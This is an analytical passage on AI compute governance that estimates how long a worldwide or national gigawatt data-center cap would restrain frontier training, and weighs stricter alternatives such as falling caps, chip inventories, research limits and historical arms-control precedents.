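CNAS also considered a fixed regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOP. It expected frontier runs to reach 10^28 FLOP by the late 2020s, and estimated that algorithmic progress would then take about five more years to get the same performance from 10^26. Its doubling time of 8.4 months gives 4.7 years for this hundredfold gap, compared with 4.2 in the table. Some other figures in CNAS's report fall faster than its assumptions allow. It projected that a restricted developer's cost of matching a 2026 frontier model would drop from over $10 billion to around $50 million in four years, a factor of 200, but its doubling time would give a factor of only about 50.

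Recent evidence suggests a much shorter lag than CNAS projected. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. The best of these open models, GLM-5.3, comes from Z.ai, a Chinese developer. The comparison is imperfect because it covers only one field and groups models by how they were released, not by their developers' access to chips. CNAS had also assumed "maximally effective" export controls, and the actual controls fell short of that. Epoch found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia, and Chinese developers could learn from the leaders' models.

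If everyone obeyed a worldwide gigawatt ban, there would be no larger sites to learn from, so the six-to-seven-month figure is of little use for estimating the ban's lifetime. It is more relevant to a ban in one country. At a catch-up rate of 10- to 16-fold a year, with refresh allowed, a capped developer would close a tenfold gap in nine to ten months.

### Which inputs change the answer most

The table below varies one input at a time for a capability with a gap of 100. The starting point is the middle scenario with refresh allowed, in which the ban lasts 3.2 years.

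| Input | Change | Lifetime (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic gain | 1.5× or 6× a year instead of 3× | 6.2 or 2.2 |
| Compute gap | 10 or 1,000 instead of 100 | 1.6 or 4.8 |
| Chip refresh | barred at all permitted sites | 4.2 |
| Hardware gain | 1.05× or 1.3× a year instead of 1.4× | 4.0 or 3.4 |
| Number of linked sites | three instead of one | 2.4 |
| Training compute of a gigawatt site | half or twice as much | 3.7 or 2.7 |
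| Length of training runs | grows 15% a year | 2.9 |
| True IT power of a "gigawatt" site | 1.4 GW | 3.0 |

The lifetime depends most on the rate of algorithmic gain, and the plausible range for that rate is wider than the three scenarios cover. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho gives an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold a year, which implies a lifetime of 4.5 years at the low rate and 1.1 years at the high one. His best guess of tenfold a year implies 1.7 years. These rates include gains from copying stronger models, so they are probably too high for a capability that nobody has reached, but they show how uncertain the estimate is.

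The next input is the compute gap, where a tenfold error changes the lifetime by 1.6 years at the middle rates. Such an error is easy to make for a capability that no model has yet. Two people who agree on every growth rate will still disagree by more than three years about the ban's lifetime if one expects AI systems to automate most research at 10^28 FLOP and the other expects it at 10^30.

Errors in the site's power or computing speed matter much less. Even if an owner hid 400 MW from inspectors, the ban would stop limiting frontier AI less than three months early at the middle rates. Longer training runs also have little effect, even if their length grows as fast as Epoch AI expects.

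The errors can add up, however. The ban would last only about seven months with a gap of 10, the high algorithmic rate and three linked sites, but more than 11 years with a gap of 100, the low algorithmic rate and no new chips at any permitted site. Better measurements of algorithmic progress at constant compute would narrow this range more than better estimates of power would. If researchers established that the gain under a cap is between 2.5- and 4-fold a year, the lifetime for a gap of 100 would be between 2.7 and 3.7 years.

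## Making a cap last longer

Governments can make a cap last longer by lowering the limit on sites, slowing the growth in each site's effective compute, or both. Cutting the permitted compute by a factor of k adds ln(k) / ln(g) years, where g is the yearly growth factor. Slowing the growth multiplies the cap's whole lifetime. The table applies this to the worldwide gigawatt ban and a capability with a compute gap of 100, assuming chips improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms threefold.

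| Change to the ban | Lifetime (years) | What inspectors have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | power of large sites |
| Cap falls 4.2-fold a year until it reaches 10 MW | 6.4 | power of ever smaller sites |
| Computing speed frozen at a gigawatt site's present level | 4.2 | number and type of chips |
| Computing speed limited to 10^20 FLOP per second | 6.4 | number and type of chips |
| No chip refresh, and no better chips at new sites | 4.2 | identity of each chip |
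| Total capacity limited, where developers would otherwise link ten sites | 3.2 instead of 1.6 | who owns all the chips |
| Research limits halve the algorithmic gain to 1.5-fold | 6.2 | what researchers work on |
| Research limits end algorithmic gains | 13.7 | what researchers work on |

### Lowering the cap every year

To hold effective compute constant, the cap has to fall as fast as chips and algorithms improve. At the middle rate of 4.2-fold a year, a 1 GW cap must fall to about 240 MW after one year and 57 MW after two.

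| Years after the start | Cap if growth is 2.1-fold (MW) | Cap if growth is 4.2-fold (MW) | Cap if growth is 8.4-fold (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 476 | 238 | 119 |
| 2 | 227 | 57 | 14 |
| 3 | 108 | 13 | 1.7 |

Legislators would have to write the schedule without knowing the true growth rate, but a wrong guess can still make the cap last longer. If they plan for 4.2-fold annual growth and it turns out to be 8.4-fold, effective compute at a permitted site doubles every year instead of staying constant. With a floor of 10 MW, the cap then lasts 4.3 years, versus 2.2 years if it stays at a gigawatt.

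The floor is there because inspectors can't enforce a cap on sites they can't find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how detection weakens as sites shrink, and cites a test in which a program that searches satellite images recognized every data center above 10 MW and missed all four below it. The sample is small, and intelligence agencies may do better, but the physical reason is convincing. A 10 MW site needs cooling equipment that looks odd on a building of its size, whereas a 1 MW site can use the same chillers as a hospital or a hotel. At the middle rates, the schedule reaches 10 MW after 3.2 years.

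A lower cap means more sites. If the world's AI chips need about 45 GW, they would fill 45 sites at a gigawatt each or about 790 sites at 57 MW each. Existing sites are also hard to check by satellite. If the owner of a gigawatt site switches off three quarters of the racks but leaves the cooling fans in place, inspectors who count the fans would still estimate a gigawatt. They would need electricity meters or proof that the owner had removed the equipment.

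Owners of existing large sites bear most of the cost. The hardware and building for Colossus 1 cost about $37 million per megawatt, based on figures from Pilz and colleagues. Cutting one site from 1,000 to 238 MW would therefore idle about $28 billion of equipment and construction in the first year. The owner could move the chips elsewhere but would lose most of the building's value. Governments have accepted such losses before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

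### Limiting computing speed instead of power

A limit in FLOP per second prevents better chips from increasing a site's total computing speed, because the owner has to install fewer of them. A limit of 10^20 FLOP per second allows about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed. A site at that limit uses less power with each generation of hardware.

| Hardware | H100-equivalents per MW | Power at the limit (MW) |
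|---|---|---|
| 2024, as in the first Colossus 1 | 720 | 139 |
| 2026, as in Colossus 2 | 1,160 | 86 |
| 2028, as projected for Meta Hyperion | 2,200 | 45 |

Such a site could supply about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, or 60% of Grok 4's training compute. Most of the extra lifetime in the first table comes from setting the cap this low, not from changing its unit, since freezing speed at a gigawatt site's present level adds only one year.

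A speed limit needs a definition that owners can't get around by changing the precision of their arithmetic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes one in a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a halt to progress toward AI much smarter than humans. It multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers the chip processes, so an H100 gets nearly the same score in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic.

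Inspectors have to count the chips and identify their type to verify a limit on computing speed, because a power reading isn't enough. A site drawing 139 MW complies if it uses 2024 hardware, but with 2028 hardware it has three times the permitted speed.

Meters inside the chips could eventually replace much of this work. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that the H100 already has counters for its operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and the chip's control software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

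### Banning chip refresh

A ban on replacing old chips with better ones adds as much time to a cap as a freeze on computing speed does, but only if the ban also keeps better chips out of new sites.

A ban on replacing chips is hard to apply in practice because chips wear out. Scher and colleagues put the typical life of an AI chip at only a few years. A complete ban would slowly shut the site down, and a ban that allows identical replacements would force manufacturers to keep making old models. Letting owners install newer chips up to the same total speed is simpler, but it makes the rule a limit on total computing speed.

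Either version needs an inventory of chips. The draft treaty contains a suitable one, though for a different purpose. Governments would register the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial number of the chips in every cluster above a small size, and update the register at least every 90 days. Owners would give two weeks' notice before moving chips and could destroy them only under supervision. Inspectors could then check a refresh ban by comparing a sample of racks with the register.

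### Limiting total capacity

None of these rules stops a developer from linking permitted sites. Linking ten sites shortens the cap's lifetime by 1.6 years at the middle rates, whatever the limit on each site. A ceiling on the total computing capacity of a company or country would prevent this workaround.

Stopping companies from adding sites could also slow research. This would lengthen a cap's lifetime for a gap of 100 from 4.5 to 6.2 years, at the rates of algorithmic progress from Whitfill and colleagues' model with human researchers.

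Such a ceiling is easiest to apply at the factory. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all advanced AI processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let its governing council limit yearly chip production to what is needed to replace old chips and allow modest growth.

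Chips already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to an owner. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. A million chips as fast as H100s would fill ten sites at the 10^20 limit.

A ceiling on total capacity also burdens ordinary users more than any other hardware rule, because every chip used for training is one fewer for serving customers. Under a site cap, a company can serve its customers from more buildings.

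### Thresholds in proposed agreements

Published proposals mostly limit training compute or computing speed rather than power. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four from 2025: the draft by Scher's group, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, and a plan for a "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues. The last column shows how long a one-gigawatt site, at its present speed, would take to reach the training limit.

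| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Speed banned above (FLOP per second) | Licensing or monitoring above | Time for a gigawatt site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^19 | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^17 FLOP per second | 28 days |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^20 | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^18 FLOP per second | 28 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none | none | 7 hours |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | none | 10^22 FLOP, or 16 H100-equivalents | 41 minutes |

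All four are far stricter than a gigawatt ban. A site at Aguirre's speed limit would take about eleven months at 35% utilization to reach his training limit, so the two limits are fairly closely matched. In Miotti's plan, one site at the speed limit would need nine years to reach the training limit, so the speed limit is the main constraint. It allows the computing power of about 10,000 H100s, which would take 8.6 MW on Colossus 2's hardware, so a site at the limit would be smaller than those satellites reliably find.

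Scher and colleagues set their training limit below several existing models because nobody knows at what scale dangerous capabilities appear, and because they want a margin for improvements in algorithms. They also set a limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of models that exist when the treaty takes effect, since many of these are free to download and governments can't recall them.

A limit on training compute, like a power cap, has to fall on a schedule. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a limit of 10^27 FLOP has to drop to about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP after two years to keep preventing the same capability.

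The draft treaty has a technical body adjust the thresholds. If delay would endanger security, the body's director can change them at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council approves it. The council starts with the United States and China as its only members and acts by consensus, so either could block a permanent reduction. Under a built-in schedule, the limit would fall by default, and the burden would be on whoever wanted to stop it. The draft also provides for a review conference every three years and for tests of newly trained models, which could show when a threshold has become too high.

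Revisions can also raise a threshold. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Ansari notes that the act allows updates but contains no formula for them, and that one group of experts has recommended raising the threshold to 10^26. Raising it makes sense if the aim is to single out the largest models for extra paperwork, but it is the wrong direction for a limit meant to keep models below a fixed level of capability.

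### Why some proposals also limit research

Hardware rules don't restrict algorithmic gains, which at the middle rates account for about three quarters of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Barnett's catalog of innovations suggests that scarce compute alone wouldn't stop these gains. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* makes a similar point about DeepSeek-V3, whose developers had limited access to the best chips, but adds that the developers' most important methods work best at scale.

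Scher and colleagues therefore pair their compute limits with limits on research. The draft restricts work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across unmonitored sites, better ways of manufacturing AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. These restrictions cover both parts of g and the linking of sites.

One of their three reasons is that the compute needed for a given capability falls steadily, by a factor they take to be three a year. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. To keep the same capability out of reach, that limit would have to drop below a single H100 after two and a half years, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers.

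Another problem is that progress comes in jumps. They cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of average progress. A treaty might survive slow progress, because inspectors would have time to lower the thresholds, but fail after one discovery of this size. They also worry that approaches to AI unlike today's might need far less compute, in which case a limit on chips would do little.

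*The Closing Window*, Barnett's 2026 paper, says restraint without research limits would work for only "a few months". Barnett has in mind a regime like Scher's, with a training limit below existing models. Developers could then learn from stronger models, so the faster catch-up rates apply. Even so, going from 10^24 FLOP to the capability of Grok 4 means closing a 500-fold gap, which takes a year and a half at 60-fold a year and well over two years at 10- to 16-fold. The estimate is right only if danger begins not far above the limit. Nobody can rule that out, which is his reason for caution. For a gigawatt ban, "a few months" looks too pessimistic, since a tenfold gap takes 1.6 years to close at the middle rates.

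### Objections to research limits

Enforcement is the most obvious difficulty. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They propose interviews, checks on where researchers work, resident auditors and protection for whistleblowers. These measures might work for large projects, but they concede that a new approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers. *The Closing Window* adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments may not open their secret programs to foreign inspectors. If AI systems learn to do the research themselves, monitoring people will achieve much less.

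The draft would also seriously restrict scientific freedom. Governments would have to prevent people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. The draft exempts research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, but a method that makes a diagnostic model cheaper to train may do the same for a general one, so an official would have to decide whether the exemption applies.

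Since 1946, the United States has treated nuclear weapons research as secret from the moment it is created. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against a magazine that planned to describe the hydrogen bomb. Machine learning is also a much larger and more open field than bomb design, with about 70,000 people attending its main conferences.

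Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that their plan would forgo useful AI, hurt companies and financial markets, and give governments powers they could abuse. They defend the plan by weighing these costs against a chance of human extinction that many experts put at around 10%. The case for research limits therefore depends much more on the size of that danger than on any growth rate. The costs may well be acceptable to a reader who shares the 10% estimate, but someone who thinks the risk is tiny, or that a slower and safer course is available without controls on research, has little reason to agree.

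### Computer exports in the 1990s

The United States has tried to hold a fixed line against improving computers before. In the 1990s exporters needed a license to sell fast computers to many countries. The government measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). For a group of countries that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, the limits changed as follows:

| Announced | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
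|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limit for civilian buyers rose 27-fold in just over six years, and the one for military buyers 95-fold, mainly because ordinary business machines kept reaching the old limits. A 1995 Stanford University study for the U.S. government argued that a limit is useful only if it is above the speed of machines too common to control and below the speed that important military uses require. As common machines got faster, this range narrowed. Manufacturers also complained of losing sales. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, called the system ineffective because buyers could link many slower computers into a fast one.

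The lesson applies best to low limits on computing speed. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few people own that many. If performance per dollar keeps rising 49% a year, the same computing speed will cost about $68,000 in 2030 and $9,000 in 2035. Small firms and universities would then exceed the limit, and they would press governments to raise it just when better algorithms made it necessary to lower it.

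The comparison with export controls on computers is weaker for large sites. Exporters were selling thousands of finished machines, and foreign rivals could often supply similar ones. A gigawatt data center stays where it is and won't become ordinary office equipment. If only one country had a cap, its developers would immediately complain that foreign competitors were allowed more, but they couldn't make that complaint about a worldwide cap.

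### The missile freeze of 1972

SALT I, a set of agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, is a closer match for a power cap because it limited what satellites could count. Scher and colleagues note that it froze the number of launchers for long-range ballistic missiles. The freeze was part of the Interim Agreement of May 1972, which ran for five years and did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. The United States had started deploying missiles whose warheads could each hit a different target in 1970, and it kept deploying them during the freeze.

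The two governments exchanged launcher counts for the next treaty, SALT II, in June 1979. Multiplying the American counts by the usual number of warheads on each missile gives the following:

| American missiles, 1979 | Launchers | Warheads per missile | Warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan II and Minuteman II | 504 | 1 | 504 |
| Minuteman III | 550 | 3 | 1,650 |
| Polaris (counting its cluster as one) | 160 | 1 | 160 |
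| Poseidon | 496 | about 10 | about 4,960 |
| Total | 1,710 | | about 7,270 |

With one warhead each, the same 1,710 launchers would have carried 1,710 warheads. The Soviet Union had no missiles of the new type in service in 1972, but in 1979 it had 752 launchers for them.

The negotiators had anticipated part of the problem and agreed that neither side would increase the dimensions of its missile silos by more than 10–15% when modernizing them. But a silo that is 15% wider and 15% deeper has 52% more volume. The Soviet Union also used more of the space in its existing silos, replacing SS-11 missiles with much heavier SS-19s that carried up to six warheads. SALT II limited the growth in volume to 32% and restricted the number of warheads per missile, but it never entered into force.

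A limit on a data center's floor area has the same weakness as the silo rule. New chips can increase the computing power inside the same building, just as added warheads increased the firepower inside the same silo. SALT II addressed this by limiting the contents, which for a data center would mean limiting computing speed. Both limits depend on knowing what is inside.

But a missile can lift only so much, which limits the number of warheads per launcher. Computing per megawatt also has a limit, but it is much further off, and better algorithms add gains that counting equipment would not reveal. Ten data centers can also train a single model together, while ten missiles in separate silos can't combine into a larger one. Finally, the harm missiles can do grows with the number of warheads, so even an imperfect freeze helps. If one sufficiently capable model is enough for a catastrophe, a failure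 at a single site is enough to defeat the cap.

### A temporary cap as a first step

Supporters of a gigawatt ban can accept all this and still want one, because governments could introduce it now. Inspectors can already estimate the power of large sites, whereas chip meters and research controls need years of preparation. A ban would give governments a reason to register sites, install electricity meters and train inspectors. At the more realistic growth rates for large sites, it would also leave developers eight or nine months behind where they would otherwise have been after three years. Scher and colleagues outline a similar progression for their own treaty, in which the United States and China would first share information and track chips, then announce large training runs in advance, and finally accept binding limits.

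Whether a cap lasts long enough depends on what has to be ready before it stops working. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant chip meters would take five and a half to eight years to come into wide use. A fixed gigawatt ban with a gap of 100 lasts 3.2 years at the middle rates, so it would run out before the meters were in wide use. If the cap fell on schedule to 10 MW, it would last 6.4 years, which might be just long enough. Either version would give less time if only one country adopted it. Scher and colleagues guess that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months after a complete American pause.

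Critics can reply that a weak cap is worse than none, because it lets politicians claim to have dealt with the problem. The cap would visibly stop the largest building projects while permitted sites became four times as capable each year. Voters and legislators who judged it by the buildings would think it was working until a permitted site trained the model they had feared. The missile freeze also shows that a follow-up agreement can come late. Its five years ended in 1977, and the governments didn't sign the next treaty until 1979.

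A site cap could also make stricter rules harder to introduce later. Scher and colleagues want chips in as few monitored facilities as possible, so that inspectors can watch them and governments can switch them off. A cap on the size of each site pushes companies to spread chips over more sites and to research better ways of training across them, which the draft treaty would restrict. *The Closing Window* lists the spread of hardware and advances in distributed training among developments that would be difficult to reverse.

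This last objection is the most serious because it holds even if politicians aren't fooling themselves. Careful drafting could answer much of it. The law could count linked sites as one, lower the cap each year unless legislators vote to stop, and require owners to register every site above a few megawatts from the first day. Without those provisions, a ban on gigawatt sites would probably delay the largest training runs by some months and make inspectors' job harder afterwards.
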